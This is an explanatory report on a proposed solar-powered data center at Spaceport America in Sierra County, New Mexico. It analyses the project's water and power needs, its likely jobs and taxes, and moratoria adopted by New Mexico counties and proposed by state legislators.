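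A data center also needs water for purposes other than cooling. Builders use it to mix concrete and to keep down dust, which the FAA expected at the Spaceport, according to its review. Workers need bathrooms, the buildings need fire protection, and dusty solar panels may need washing. The August accounts give no amounts for these uses. For a small building the amounts would be modest, but together they could easily exceed the water needed to top off the coolant.

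### Could one machine make enough water from air?

Jason Bak had promised in Socorro that the "vast majority" of a much larger project's water would come from the air. He told Bowling that if it worked in New Mexico, it would work in many other places.

The most common machines are essentially large dehumidifiers. A fan draws air over a cold coil, water condenses on the coil, and filters make the water fit to drink. According to the EPA (2019), output depends heavily on air temperature and humidity, and commercial machines produce 1,000 to more than 10,000 liters (about 260 to more than 2,600 gallons) a day.

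In August the developer's side said one unit could produce 125,000 gallons a year, or about 342 gallons a day. The Citizen's article doesn't name a model, but a reader who commented on it compared the figure with the output of the WaterCube 1000. That comparison is useful even if the developer planned to use a different machine. The WaterCube produces at least 1,000 gallons a day at 80 degrees Fahrenheit and 60 percent relative humidity, according to Genesis Systems' *WC 1000 WaterCube® 1000 Spec Sheet* (2024).

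The developer was therefore claiming about a third of the manufacturer's rating, which is plausible in desert air if the machine runs all year.

When a speaker answered doubts about the dry climate in August, he also said the units could run only in the monsoon, the summer rainy season. One unit of this size probably could not make 125,000 gallons in that time. Forecasters usually count the monsoon from June 15 to September 30, which is 108 days, so the unit would have to average 1,157 gallons a day. That is more than its rating, and the air is usually drier than the rating assumes.

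Relative humidity can be misleading here, because warm air holds much more water than cold air at the same percentage. The table shows how much water the air contains in different conditions, along with the dew point, the temperature to which a machine has to cool the air before water condenses. Except for the maker's rating, the conditions are examples of desert weather, not measurements from the Spaceport.

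| Conditions | Temperature | Relative humidity | Water in a cubic meter of air | Dew point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's rating | 80°F | 60% | 15 grams | 65°F |
| Warm monsoon afternoon | 90°F | 35% | 12 grams | 59°F |
| Dry spring afternoon | 80°F | 15% | 4 grams | 28°F |
| Cold winter morning | 40°F | 50% | 3 grams | 23°F |

On the monsoon afternoon, the air holds about four-fifths as much water as in the maker's test, and a machine could collect water fairly well. On the spring afternoon, it holds only a quarter as much, and the coil would have to be below freezing, so it would collect frost. A machine that absorbs moisture into a material and then heats the material can avoid the frost, but there is still little water in the air to collect.

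The manufacturers' own operating limits support the same conclusion. For a smaller Genesis model, Water Online (2023) lists humidity above 35 percent as ideal, while GlobalSpec's *Fresh water supplied from the air* gives an efficient range of 40 to 100 percent humidity and temperatures above 59 degrees. Watergen, another manufacturer, lists a machine that works at humidity as low as 15 percent. It produces up to 264 gallons a day, but only 145 at 80 degrees and 60 percent humidity, the same conditions Genesis uses.

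Making the water would add little to the electricity use of a project this small. Genesis Systems claims on its *WaterCube 1000* page that the machine uses one kilowatt-hour per gallon. The page also lists a power draw of 52 kilowatts, or about 1.25 kilowatt-hours per gallon if the machine makes exactly 1,000 gallons in a full day. Watergen's figure works out to 1.3. These figures assume good weather. A 52-kilowatt machine that ran all year to make 125,000 gallons would use about 3.6 kilowatt-hours per gallon, but that would still add only about 1 percent to the electricity use of a five-megawatt building.

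The developer's water claim holds even under harsh assumptions, because a closed loop needs so little water. At 342 gallons a day, one air-to-water machine would fill one building's cooling system in 44 days. At a tenth of that output, filling it would take a little over 14 months. The developer could also have bought the water and had it delivered in about three large tanker trucks. Nearly all the water savings come from the sealed, dry cooling system, and the air-to-water machine is more a demonstration than a necessity.

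The Citizen compared the 15,000 gallons with what one household uses in a year. That works out to 41 gallons a day, which is too low for most households. GlobalSpec describes a 100-gallon-a-day machine as sufficient for a household of four, and at that rate 15,000 gallons would last five months. The comparison therefore made the building's water use seem higher than it would have been. One fill every decade or so, plus topping off, is much less than a family uses over the same period.

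The August speaker also suggested that the Spaceport could use the extra water, including for fuel. After the first fill of one building, a machine that performed as claimed would leave about 300 gallons a day to spare. That would be a real help to the Spaceport, which makes perhaps 700 to 2,100 gallons of treated water a day, but it is only about a third of an acre-foot a year, too little to make a noticeable difference to the county's supply.

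All of this depends on an annual figure with no published weather data behind it. The same reader asked for a model specific to the Spaceport, covering dry-season output, electricity use and the net amount of water. That was a fair request, and a developer who had been talking to the Spaceport for five years should have been able to meet it. Several months of readings from a rented machine would have been better than a model.

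### How far 25 acres of solar panels would go

The Citizen wrote that each building would use "about 5 megawatts of electricity per hour." The unit is wrong, because a megawatt is already a rate of energy use. A five-megawatt building at full load uses five megawatt-hours in an hour, 120 in a day and 43,800 in a year.

The article puts the solar panels for each building at 20 to 25 acres. At four or five acres per megawatt, a common rule of thumb for solar farms, that is the right amount of land for panels with a peak output of five megawatts. But panels reach their peak only in strong sun, while the computers would run all night. Whoever made the estimate seems to have matched the panels' peak output to the building's constant demand. This mistake is common and usually harmless, but here it may have hidden the biggest problem with the plan.

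A recent project in southern Colorado suggests that the panels would fall short even at noon. Its two neighboring solar arrays, built to supply the power wholesaler Tri-State, will together produce up to 140 megawatts on 1,024 acres, or 7.3 acres per megawatt. At the same spacing, 20 to 25 acres would hold 2.7 to 3.4 megawatts of panels.

Solar farms in the Southwest with panels that follow the sun average about 30 percent of their peak output over a year, counting nights and clouds. If the Spaceport array did the same, it would produce 7,200 to 9,000 megawatt-hours a year. That would cover 16 to 21 percent of one building's use, leaving a shortfall of about 35,000 to 37,000 megawatt-hours.

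The solar array would fall short even under more generous assumptions. Fitting a full five megawatts of panels onto the site would raise the yearly output to about 13,100 megawatt-hours, or 30 percent of the need. An array with the Colorado spacing would supply at most 68 percent, even if it could somehow run at its peak day and night. The data center would need a little less power if it didn't always run at full load, but more if the five megawatts covered only the computers and not the closed-loop cooling.

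Batteries would not make up the shortfall, because the building would use everything the panels produced, even at midday, leaving nothing to store.

To run one building on solar power alone, the developer would have needed about 17 megawatts of panels on 122 acres, and more to get through the winter. The building would also have needed roughly 75 megawatt-hours of batteries to last through a winter night, with its 15 or so hours of darkness and weak sun. A heavily overcast day could have required up to 120 megawatt-hours more. Most developers would install generators instead of buying extra batteries they would need only a few times a year.

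The project could have been solar-powered in a meaningful sense, but only on more land than the 50 acres the developer had asked for. Two buildings would need about 244 acres of panels. The Spaceport has the land, as this is a little over 1 percent of the site, and McLaughlin's presentation advertises more than 340 days of sunshine a year. But a larger array would have required a larger sublease and cost much more.

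As described, the data center would have bought most of its electricity. Each building would have needed an average of about four megawatts of outside power, and the full five at night. The obvious supplier is Sierra Electric Cooperative, which Tri-State lists among its New Mexico members. At Santa Fe County's rate of 1,000 homes per megawatt, the two buildings' combined 10 megawatts would supply 10,000 homes, which is probably more than the number of occupied homes in Sierra County.

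It is unclear whether the cooperative could have served them, because no public figure is readily available for its spare capacity or for the capacity of the line to the Spaceport. Ten megawatts is a small load for a regional supplier but could be a very large one for a rural cooperative's local equipment. For comparison, the smaller of the two Colorado arrays, which will serve Tri-State members in southern Colorado and New Mexico, has a peak of 40 megawatts. It should average about 12 megawatts, only slightly more than the two Spaceport buildings would use.

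The Authority had promoted the project's solar power well before the dispute began. McLaughlin's slides for a legislative committee in September 2025 included the line "Negotiations underway for a solar-powered data center." The project was therefore not entirely secret in the nine months before Hurley confirmed the talks to the Citizen, although few residents would have seen the slide.

A data center also needs an outside fiber-optic connection. The Spaceport had only one fiber-optic provider, and in January 2026 the Authority asked the board that distributes the spaceport tax revenue for $500,000 toward a second. One of its reasons was that data centers "consistently require redundant fiber infrastructure." The request doesn't mention Bak or a specific project, so it doesn't contradict board chairman James Paxon's denial in June, but it did raise the possibility of data centers at the Spaceport.

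### The same sums for a hyperscale center

The commissioners' findings about water and power in Resolution 2026-51 concern data centers in general. The water finding describes the coolant system in the August plan poorly. The power finding fits the plan better, at least by the standards of such a sparsely populated county.

The table compares one of the Spaceport buildings with a 100-megawatt center, which is at the small end of hyperscale. It uses the same assumptions as above and the developer's ratio of 3,000 gallons of coolant per megawatt.

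| | 5 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity a year | 43,800 MWh | 876,000 MWh |
| Land for enough solar panels | 122 acres | About 2,400 acres |
| Water to fill a closed loop | 15,000 gallons | 300,000 gallons |
| Water for fully evaporative cooling | 47,000 gallons a day | 940,000 gallons a day |

A 100-megawatt data center could in principle run on solar power at the Spaceport, but the panels would cover about 13 percent of the site. The center would also need around 1,500 megawatt-hours of storage to run through one winter night.

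Bak's Socorro plan, like the one at the Spaceport, had too little land to run on solar power alone. It combined two gigawatts of demand, according to its directory listing, with 10,000 acres. That is five acres per megawatt, the same ratio as at the Spaceport, where a five-megawatt building would have had 25 acres. Solar panels covering every acre would have supplied about a fifth of the electricity. Bak had also mentioned nuclear power, so he may have expected to need other sources. Still, the matching ratios suggest that the Spaceport project would not have been much of a test of the Socorro project's power supply, because both would have relied on outside power for most of their needs.

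A closed-loop data center uses little water on its own site, but outside power can still require water, because many power plants use it for cooling or to control pollution. Project Jupiter's two gas-fired plants, the nearest example, need nearly a million gallons of water a day, or about 1,100 acre-feet a year, according to the state engineer's office, as reported in *Project Jupiter water use claim rankles opponents and supporters* (2026). That is more than a 100-megawatt data center would consume through evaporative cooling.

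So the commissioners' finding about water is true of only some hyperscale centers. Even a 100-megawatt center with evaporative cooling would use more than 1,000 acre-feet of groundwater a year, or about as much every 20 minutes as the Spaceport building would need for its first fill. The same center with a dry closed loop and solar or wind power could use less water than many farms. A size limit in megawatts would not distinguish between these designs, so the county would have to ask about the cooling equipment and the source of the electricity.

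Ordinary machines that make water from air could not realistically supply evaporative cooling at that scale. To get 940,000 gallons a day, a 100-megawatt center would need about 940 units like the WaterCube 1000, all producing their full rating. They would draw about 49 megawatts, half as much as the data center itself. A chiller could remove the same heat with much less electricity and no water.

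Machines that run on waste heat might do better. AirJoule, which makes them, has an agreement to supply water to a planned 600-megawatt, gas-powered data center campus in Hubbard, Texas, and expected to start installing equipment in the second quarter of 2026, according to w.media's *Nexus Data Centers to develop a new sustainable AI data center* (2025). The heat is free, which removes the biggest cost. But 100 units produce only up to 300,000 liters a day, or about 79,000 gallons, according to Latitude Media. That is enough to cool about eight megawatts by evaporation, so the Texas campus would need roughly 7,000 units to cool all its computers that way. Central Texas is also generally more humid than the Jornada del Muerto, so the same machines would collect less water in Sierra County.

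## What might the county have gained or lost financially?

Neither Jason Bak nor the Spaceport Authority appears to have published an estimate of the jobs, rent or taxes that the Spaceport data center would bring. The 580 jobs Bowling reported were Bak's figure for a solar panel factory that would have supplied the Socorro project. Bak's claim of $50 million a year in local economic impact was also about Socorro. The Spaceport plan had about 1/200 of Socorro's land and power, so scaling the claim down in proportion gives $250,000 a year. The original figure came with no published basis, so the scaled-down one is no more reliable.

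### Construction work and permanent jobs

Joan Baker, the union worker who spoke in favor of data centers at the July meeting, wanted construction jobs for the young people she planned to train. Research from Virginia, the state with the most data centers, gives a rough idea of how many jobs there might have been. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state legislature's audit commission reported that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running.

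The two buildings discussed in August totaled about 22,000 square feet, or 9 percent of that size. At the same ratios, they would have needed about 130 construction workers at the peak and four or five permanent staff.

An estimate based on floor area probably understates the number of permanent jobs, because even a small data center may need someone on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for vacations and sick leave, and two posts take about 10. A developer who monitored the computers remotely could need fewer people, while guards and solar maintenance would add a few. A reasonable estimate for a 10-megawatt site is about 10 permanent jobs, with a likely range of five to 15.

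Ten jobs would matter in Sierra County. They would equal 18 percent of the 56 direct jobs that New Mexico State University's economists attributed to the Spaceport there in 2024. However, some of the ten might go to technicians who commute from Las Cruces.

Baker had asked where her trainees would work. One answer was the Spaceport, where the Authority had about $36 million of construction under way in 2026. According to Spaceport America, this included a $16.8 million hangar, a $16 million reception center due to be finished in June 2027 and a $3.2 million roof. The data center could have provided more work after that, but no published document would have required the developer to hire local people.

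Nate Stephens's industrial district might have created more lasting jobs, but he gave no figures in the remarks the Sierra County Citizen reported. Geothermal heat can run a power plant or warm greenhouses, and industry can use brackish water after treatment. But treatment is expensive even on a small scale; the Spaceport's new reverse osmosis system cost about $1.25 million. The moratorium covers only data centers, so it leaves most of his idea untouched. The moratorium would hurt the district mainly if investors needed a data center as the first big customer for the power.

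### Rent and taxes from a private building

The data center would have paid rent to the Spaceport Authority, its landlord under the sublease. The Authority in turn pays rent to the State Land Office, which passes its earnings to schools and other public institutions. None of this money goes to the county government. The public accounts of the 2025 lease don't include details of its rent or whether the State Land Office gets a share of what subtenants pay.

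The Authority expected to use up its $2.04 million reserve in the fiscal year ending in June 2027 and still be short, according to McLaughlin. A data center would have been a steadier source of income than Virgin Galactic, whose payments depend partly on whether it is flying. But for rent alone to cover the $975,000 McLaughlin requested from legislators, the Authority would have had to charge $19,500 an acre each year for 50 acres, which is implausible for undeveloped desert. It could also have charged for services.

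Property tax was probably the county's largest potential gain. New Mexico exempts state-owned land, but a building that a private company owns on that land is ordinarily taxable, as is most business equipment. If the Authority had owned the buildings and rented them out, as it does with Virgin Galactic's, they would have been exempt. A county can also use industrial revenue bonds to take title to a project. This removes most of the property tax, and the county can negotiate smaller payments in return. Doña Ana County used such bonds for Project Jupiter.

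Property tax revenue could have been substantial. Data centers often cost around $10 million per megawatt to build, not counting the computers, so a 10-megawatt site might cost $100 million. New Mexico taxes property on a third of its value. At an illustrative rate of $20 per $1,000 of taxable value, the buildings and their equipment would owe about $667,000 in the first year. The county would share that with schools and other public bodies, and the amount would fall as the equipment aged. Bak would also have to raise the $100 million first.

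Gross receipts tax would have brought in money mostly during construction. The 0.25 percent Spaceport tax would yield $25,000 on every $10 million of taxable building work, and other state and local gross receipts taxes would also apply. Once the data center opened, its services to customers in other states would generally not be taxable in New Mexico, although its electricity purchases would be.

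| Payment | Who would collect it | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sublease rent | Spaceport Authority | A low negotiated rent |
| Rent under the main lease | State Land Office, for schools and other institutions | The terms of the 2025 lease |
| Property tax on private buildings and equipment | County treasurer, for the county, schools and other bodies | Public ownership or industrial revenue bonds |
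| Gross receipts tax on construction | State, which passes on the local shares | Deductions for some equipment |
| Gross receipts tax on computing services | State, which passes on the local shares | Customers outside New Mexico |

State law lets businesses deduct receipts from operating a spaceport, preparing payloads and launching spacecraft, according to *Economic Impact of Spaceport America, 2019-2024* (Winingham, Erickson and Vargas, 2025). Computing is not on the list, so a data center would not get this tax break. Supporters of a data center could have argued that it would help pay the Spaceport tax, which much of the Spaceport's main business avoids.

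### The tax residents already pay

Opponents judged the promises about data centers by those officials had made about the Spaceport. Sierra County voters approved the Spaceport tax in 2008 by roughly two to one, a margin of 980 votes out of about 3,110. Governor Bill Richardson and Lieutenant Governor Diane Denish said the project would bring thousands of jobs to the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters OK tax to fund spaceport*.

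The tax adds 25 cents to a $100 taxable purchase. It raises about $500,000 a year in Sierra County and $7 million in Doña Ana County, according to the Sierra County Citizen's *Spaceport is still at the mother breast*. Three-quarters of the money is pledged to the debt from building the Spaceport. Payments on that debt are $4.6 million a year through 2029, and Sierra County's share is about $250,000. Part of the rest of the tax revenue supports science education.

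At the July meeting, Connie Brown said that county taxpayers paid the Spaceport "over $16,000 a month." If anything, her figure was low, since the county's share of the debt is about $21,000 a month and the whole tax is about $42,000.

The Authority refinanced the debt in 2021, which cut the interest rate from about 4.5 percent to less than 0.8 percent and saved $8.2 million over nine years, according to Spaceport America (2021). The tax will not automatically end when the debt is paid off, because neither county's ordinance includes an expiration date. The commissioners could reconsider the tax in 2029 if they want to give residents some financial relief, whether or not a data center comes.

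Money left over after the debt payments has gone largely into more construction at the Spaceport. By June 2026 the board that distributes it had committed $22.9 million, according to the Spaceport America Regional Spaceport District. The largest amounts were $9.8 million for the hangar, $8 million for the reception center and $2.9 million for a road and utilities. The board's contribution to the hangar was up from $3 million a year earlier. In June 2025 the Authority blamed concrete prices for more than $2.5 million of the project's added cost, according to the Spaceport America Regional Spaceport District (2025).

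In January 2026 the board also voted 4–0 to approve the $500,000 for a second fiber-optic connection, which the Authority had justified partly by the needs of data centers. The Spaceport tax was therefore helping to pay for something a data center would need. James Paxon, the chairman of the county commission, voted for the funding, but his vote doesn't show that he knew about Bak's plan.

Sierra County contributes about one dollar in 15 of the tax, so others bear most of this cost, even though the construction takes place in the county. Brown has a stronger complaint about what the county has received in return.

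### The Spaceport's economic record

In a study commissioned by the Authority, Winingham and his colleagues estimated that the Spaceport accounted for 313 direct jobs in New Mexico in 2024, up from 242 in 2019. Adding jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages brought the total to 790, well short of the thousands officials had promised 16 years earlier.

Despite the statewide growth, there was a decline in Sierra County. The table gives the study's estimates of direct jobs in the two counties that pay the tax.

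| Year | Sierra County | Doña Ana County |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 110 | 133 |
| 2020 | 236 | 251 |
| 2021 | 43 | 177 |
| 2022 | 357 | 191 |
| 2023 | 74 | 357 |
| 2024 | 56 | 256 |

The economists assigned all construction by the Spaceport's tenants to Sierra County, which probably explains much of the rise and fall there. A data center would likely have followed the same pattern, with about a year of construction and then a small permanent staff.

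Winingham and colleagues estimated that Spaceport activity supported 107 jobs and $8.5 million in wages and other labor income in Sierra County in 2024, about 17 times what the Spaceport tax raises there. But that income went to the people who held the jobs, some of whom may live elsewhere, while everyone who shops in the county pays the tax. The study estimated that Spaceport activity generated only $280,800 in local tax revenue in the county that year, a little over half of what the tax raises.

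These estimates rely on tenants' own reports of their employment in an anonymous survey and on knock-on effects calculated with IMPLAN, a standard economic model. The economists left state funding out of the benefits because it isn't new money for New Mexico. But they didn't compare the benefits with what taxpayers had spent, so the study shows that the Spaceport generates activity without showing whether it was a good investment.

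The Spaceport does not yet cover its operating costs. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, it earned $6.9 million and spent $11.8 million, according to unaudited figures from McLaughlin. The state's general fund contributed $4.1 million. In the Sierra County Citizen, Kathleen Sloan put the previous year's shortfall at $15.45 million, including debt payments and construction. Without them, it was about $5.3 million.

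Tourism has also fallen short of expectations. Sloan recalls officials predicting 200,000 tourists a year, while the economists reported just over 60,400 visitors of all kinds in 2024. McLaughlin told legislators that if Virgin Galactic reached about 125 flights a year, it might attract 12,000 visitors who would spend $10.8 million. He called this an illustration, not a forecast. After nearly two decades of disappointing results, residents had good reason to want firm commitments from the next company that promised benefits.

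### Farming, tourism and the hot springs

Residents feared that a data center would hurt the county's existing businesses. No published study estimates such losses, and the plan described in August gives little reason to expect large ones. Its closed-loop cooling would use too little water to noticeably affect farms or the hot springs. Fifty acres of panels and buildings also seem unlikely to deter tourists, since the site already has a two-mile runway and rocket pads.

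A much larger center with evaporative cooling could cause real losses. Residents were reasonable to worry about what might follow a successful demonstration. That worry is a reason to limit water use and size, but it doesn't show that the first project would have hurt farmers or hotel owners.

The more immediate financial risk was that the project might fail. If the local electric cooperative upgraded its lines for a 10-megawatt customer that later closed, its other members could have to pay for the work. Someone would also have to remove the buildings, batteries and solar panels from an abandoned site. The cooperative could protect itself by requiring payment in advance, and the state could require a deposit for cleanup. Bak's unfinished projects in Illinois would have been a good reason to insist on both.

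### White Sands Missile Range

Commissioner Sandy Jones worried that a data center could cause trouble for White Sands Missile Range, which is next to the Spaceport. If he was right, the cost could far exceed anything the data center would pay. The Spaceport's customers use the range's 6,000 square miles of restricted airspace. In a statement released by Spaceport America (2025), Winingham called this airspace one of the advantages that draw tenants to New Mexico. Tenants' operations accounted for 93 percent of the Spaceport's estimated economic output in 2024.

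There is little evidence for the danger, however. The Citizen's account of Jones's remarks doesn't explain how a data center would interfere with the range, and no objection from the range or study of the risk appears to have been published. A data center doesn't need airspace. Its computers and power equipment give off some radio noise, which could disturb sensitive instruments nearby, but shielding and distance reduce it.

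A conflict between a data center and the Spaceport's future customers seems more plausible. McLaughlin's five-year plan includes attracting companies that test electromagnetic effects. Some of those tests need very little background electromagnetic noise, and others produce fields strong enough to disrupt nearby computers. The Spaceport is large enough that the Authority could probably keep a data center and the tests apart, but it would have to choose sites with both in mind and ask the range to review the plans before signing a sublease.

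## How have other New Mexico counties and the state legislature responded to data centers?

Much of New Mexico's argument over data centers in 2026 was about Project Jupiter, the $165 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle near Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County. The county's commissioners approved the project in September 2025, ten months before the Sierra County vote. Santa Fe County mentioned Project Jupiter when announcing its own moratorium, and the legislators who want a statewide moratorium cite it as their main reason.

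### Project Jupiter

The Doña Ana commissioners supported the project with $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds, as Bowling reported in *New Mexico Democratic lawmakers discuss possibilities for proposed statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Private investors buy such bonds and only the project has to repay them, so the county did not put $165 billion of public money at risk. The main cost to the public is lost property tax.

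By August 2026, several lawsuits accused Doña Ana County officials of breaking the state's Open Meetings Act and voting on draft documents. State representative Micaela Lara Cadena, a Democrat whose district is in the county, asked why, if the deal was so good, officials had "to make it in the dark," according to Salas in *Data center moratorium may come up in the next legislative session*. Sierra County's commissioners adopted a moratorium that wasn't on their agenda, so a strict appeals court ruling against Doña Ana County could help a developer challenge Sierra County under the same law.

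The developers first planned to power the campus with two gas-fired plants, then switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. The fuel cells still need a large gas supply, and the Dallas company Energy Transfer wanted to run part of a pipeline across state trust land. Land commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused to allow it in March 2026 and again on July 14, as Bowling reported in *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026).

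In her July letter, Garcia Richard wrote that the project would benefit its investors and tenants but offered no significant benefit to state lands. She called the burden on water, other natural resources and the surrounding community "extreme." An Oracle spokesperson said the new power plan would cut emissions significantly compared with the old one. Even if so, the fuel cells could still pollute heavily, as Garcia Richard claimed. She was also seeking the Democratic nomination for lieutenant governor at the time, which gave her a political reason to oppose an unpopular project.

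She had less control over Project Jupiter than over the data center at Spaceport America, which she turned down in September. The Spaceport project needed state land for its buildings, while Energy Transfer wanted to run only part of a pipeline across state land and might find a route around it. The company had 30 days to appeal and did not tell Bowling whether it would.

The redesign also changed the dispute over water. The state engineer's figure of nearly a million gallons a day was for the gas-fired plants. Oracle's spokesperson said the cooling and fuel cell systems would use less water in an average year than nine American households. At a typical 300 gallons a day each, nine households use about a million gallons a year, roughly what the gas plants would have used every day. If Oracle is right, the redesign removed most of the water problem at the site. But Oracle's figure covers only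 the finished campus, and construction also required water.

That construction water was part of a case before the state supreme court. In August the justices temporarily halted the state's proceeding on the project's air-quality permit and a state emergency authorization that let builders use water from a new well, according to Willis in *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization on hold* (2026).

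Neither halt lasted a month. On September 17 the justices unanimously rejected challenges by two environmental groups, according to KUNM's *FRI* (2026). The ruling restored the builders' access to groundwater, Kinsey reported in *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* (2026). It also let the permitting process resume, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). The decision on the air permit went back to the state Environment Department, which in July had been planning a public hearing on the fuel cells.

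The project's supporters and critics also disagree about who is getting the work. Oracle promised 4,000 construction jobs and 1,500 continuing "project-supported" jobs, and said in July that more than 440 New Mexico residents were already working on site. Lara Cadena said in August that she had looked in the parking lots and seen "not a single New Mexican license plate." License plates are poor evidence of where workers live, and Oracle's figure doesn't show what share of the workers are local, because the spokesperson didn't say how many people were on site in total.

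A jobs report could have helped. The companies had promised the county one by July 31, but the county had not given the Santa Fe New Mexican a copy when the newspaper covered the August hearing.

Oracle also promised $50 million to repair and improve the county's water system. Jason Bak is not known to have offered Sierra County anything comparable.

### Four county moratoria

At least four New Mexico counties adopted moratoria between June and October 2026. Grant County, which borders Sierra County to the west, was the latest. Its commissioners approved a one-year pause on October 22 after hearing from the developer of a data center proposed there, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Grant County commissioners approve data center moratorium* (2026). Opponents had met in Silver City beforehand to write letters and make posters.

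| | Socorro | Santa Fe | Sierra | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2026 | June 9 | June 30 | July 21 | October 22 |
| Length | One year | 18 months | 18 months | One year |
| Legal form | Unclear | Ordinance | Resolution | Unclear |
| Size threshold | Unclear | 1 megawatt | None | Unclear |
| Who studies the issue | Advisory committee of experts and residents | County staff | No one assigned | Unclear |
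| Project at the time | Green Data's 10,000-acre plan, halted a week earlier | None | Small data center at the Spaceport | One proposed data center |

Santa Fe County's moratorium is the most carefully designed of the three whose terms are clear. Commissioners Lisa Cacari Stone and Hank Hughes sponsored it, and county staff had to draft changes to the land development code and the growth plan. The commissioners also ordered staff to report on their progress at least twice during the moratorium, according to Santa Fe County. The work covers rules on groundwater, noise and waste heat, and effects on acequias, the community irrigation ditches that many farmers in northern New Mexico share.

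The commissioners changed the threshold because they worried that developers might evade the moratorium. Under the original 100-megawatt cutoff, a developer could have built a 99-megawatt data center during the moratorium, News From The States reported. The change also matters for much smaller projects, such as the buildings discussed for the Spaceport. Each would have used about five megawatts, so only the final version would have covered them.

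Bianca Sopoci-Belknap of the environmental group Earth Care called Santa Fe County's moratorium the first "proactive" one in the state. Socorro County had acted three weeks earlier, but in response to a specific plan. A county that acts before a developer arrives has a legal advantage, because no one can easily claim that it changed its rules to stop a particular company. Sierra County gave up that advantage by singling out the Spaceport proposal in its resolution.

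Socorro County is a better comparison for Sierra County because both are rural and have no zoning. Bowling attributes Socorro's lack of zoning to farmers and ranchers who didn't want the government telling them what to do on their land. Socorro's moratorium prohibits data center development on unincorporated county land, which is clearer than Sierra County's pause on "approval or support." But without zoning, Socorro County may also have trouble finding a permit to withhold, so its moratorium may not be easier to enforce.

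Socorro County, which has an advisory committee, did better than Sierra County on the work meant to be done during a moratorium. A county without zoning has to write its data center rules nearly from scratch, and a committee makes someone responsible for starting. Sierra County has no such committee, and its old planning commission had trouble filling its seats. Still, more than 60 people came to the July meeting, and some of them would probably volunteer to help with data center rules.

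Not everyone who spoke in Socorro wanted the moratorium to become permanent. Michael Hanover cited the county's declining population and said the county should be open to "responsible business." Joan Baker had made a similar argument in Sierra County. A one-year pause addresses that concern better than an 18-month one, but only if the committee finishes its recommendations in time.

U.S. Representative Gabe Vasquez, a Democrat, had urged the Socorro commissioners to act. In a statement, his office credited his public leadership with making the company pull out, but the record suggests otherwise. New Mexico Tech ended the arrangement, citing a shortage of land, and Bak was still defending his project at the meeting where the county adopted its moratorium.

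Sierra County's moratorium compares well with the others in some ways. It lasts as long as Santa Fe County's, and it has no size threshold, so developers can't avoid it by proposing smaller projects. The commissioners also sent it to the state officials who could stop the Spaceport project, and one of them stopped it. The moratorium would be weakest against a developer who wanted to build on private land, where the county has no general building permit to refuse.

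### Raton's postponed vote

Raton, a city of about 6,000 near the Colorado line, negotiated with a data center company before considering a moratorium. In February 2026, its city commission voted 3–1 for a preliminary agreement, called a memorandum of understanding, with the Colorado company Atterix. Atterix wanted to turn an old Kmart into a data center and had six months to study whether the idea would work, as Bowling reported in *Small northern New Mexico city postpones decision on data center moratorium* (2026).

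Matthew Bruff, the lawyer who filed the papers to create Atterix, told the commissioners that the project was "not a large-scale AI data center." He said it would speed up internet traffic along Interstate 25 and could use mountain air instead of water for cooling. Residents started a petition anyway, and it had nearly 400 signatures by June. The local movie theater put "No AI data center" on its marquee.

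On June 9, the same evening as the Socorro vote, Raton's commissioners were due to vote on a moratorium covering business licenses and zoning approvals for data centers. They postponed the vote because staff had not checked how the moratorium would affect the agreement with Atterix. Mayor pro tem Mark Honeyfield said the city seemed to be "doing a bait-and-switch in bad faith" and was exposing itself to liability. Another commissioner, Sally Anne Hoger, said the pause was meant to give the city time to write safeguards, not to keep data centers out.

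Honeyfield's concern was reasonable, though a preliminary agreement to study a project usually doesn't oblige a city to approve it. The risk would depend on what the agreement promised and how much Atterix had spent. Honeyfield also said the city had heard nothing from the company about the study, four months into the six allowed for it.

Sierra County had signed nothing with Bak, so it could adopt a moratorium without breaking an agreement. Raton could have withheld licenses and zoning approvals, so its moratorium would have had a much clearer effect than Sierra County's if commissioners had passed it.

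### The bill planned for 2027

Four Democratic legislators announced on July 2 that they would introduce a statewide moratorium in the 2027 session. They are Lara Cadena, Representatives Angelica Rubio and Eleanor Chávez, and Senator Carrie Hamblen. Chávez is from Albuquerque, and the other three represent parts of Doña Ana County. The session begins on January 19, according to KRWG's *NM Senate majority leader discusses proposed upcoming data center legislation* (2026), and Linda Trujillo will be the new Senate majority leader.

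The bill would prohibit new "large-scale" data centers while the state develops a framework for evaluating them. The sponsors want it to cover water use, energy demand, emissions, effects on other electricity customers and benefits to the community, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *State Lawmakers To Introduce Data Center Moratorium In Upcoming Legislative Session*. By August, they had not decided how long the moratorium would last or how to define a data center, and the length was still undecided in December.

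The definition could determine whether the bill applies to the Spaceport. The two buildings there would have used about 10 megawatts together. If legislators choose a threshold of 20 megawatts, as New York's did, or 100, as in bills in Minnesota and Oklahoma, a project of that size could go ahead under state law. Sierra County residents who want the state to block such a project would need a much lower threshold.

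At an August 11 hearing in Socorro, Lara Cadena and Rubio distinguished between data centers for cloud storage and the much larger ones for AI, whose developers often propose to generate their own power. A definition based on use would be hard to enforce because the owner can change what the computers do without changing the building. A limit in megawatts is easier to check, and legislators could combine it with limits on water use so that a small center with wasteful cooling still faces review.

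The sponsors also want to close what they call the "microgrid loophole." A microgrid is a small power system that can serve a site such as a data center without relying on the public grid. New Mexico's Energy Transition Act sets renewable energy targets for utilities of 50 percent by 2030, 80 percent by 2040 and 100 percent by 2045. Critics argue that data centers with microgrids can avoid the act's requirements. The issue goes back to a 2025 law, House Bill 93. *Data Center Impacts in New Mexico*, by Kapiloff of the conservation group Western Resource Advocates, covers the law's treatment of microgrids.

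Senator Jeff Steinborn, a Las Cruces Democrat, tried to close the loophole in the 2026 session. His Senate Bill 235 would have given regulators more authority over microgrids and required microgrids to follow the Energy Transition Act. It passed the Senate 22–20, according to the Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico Senate passes microgrid bill and more*, but the House never voted on it.

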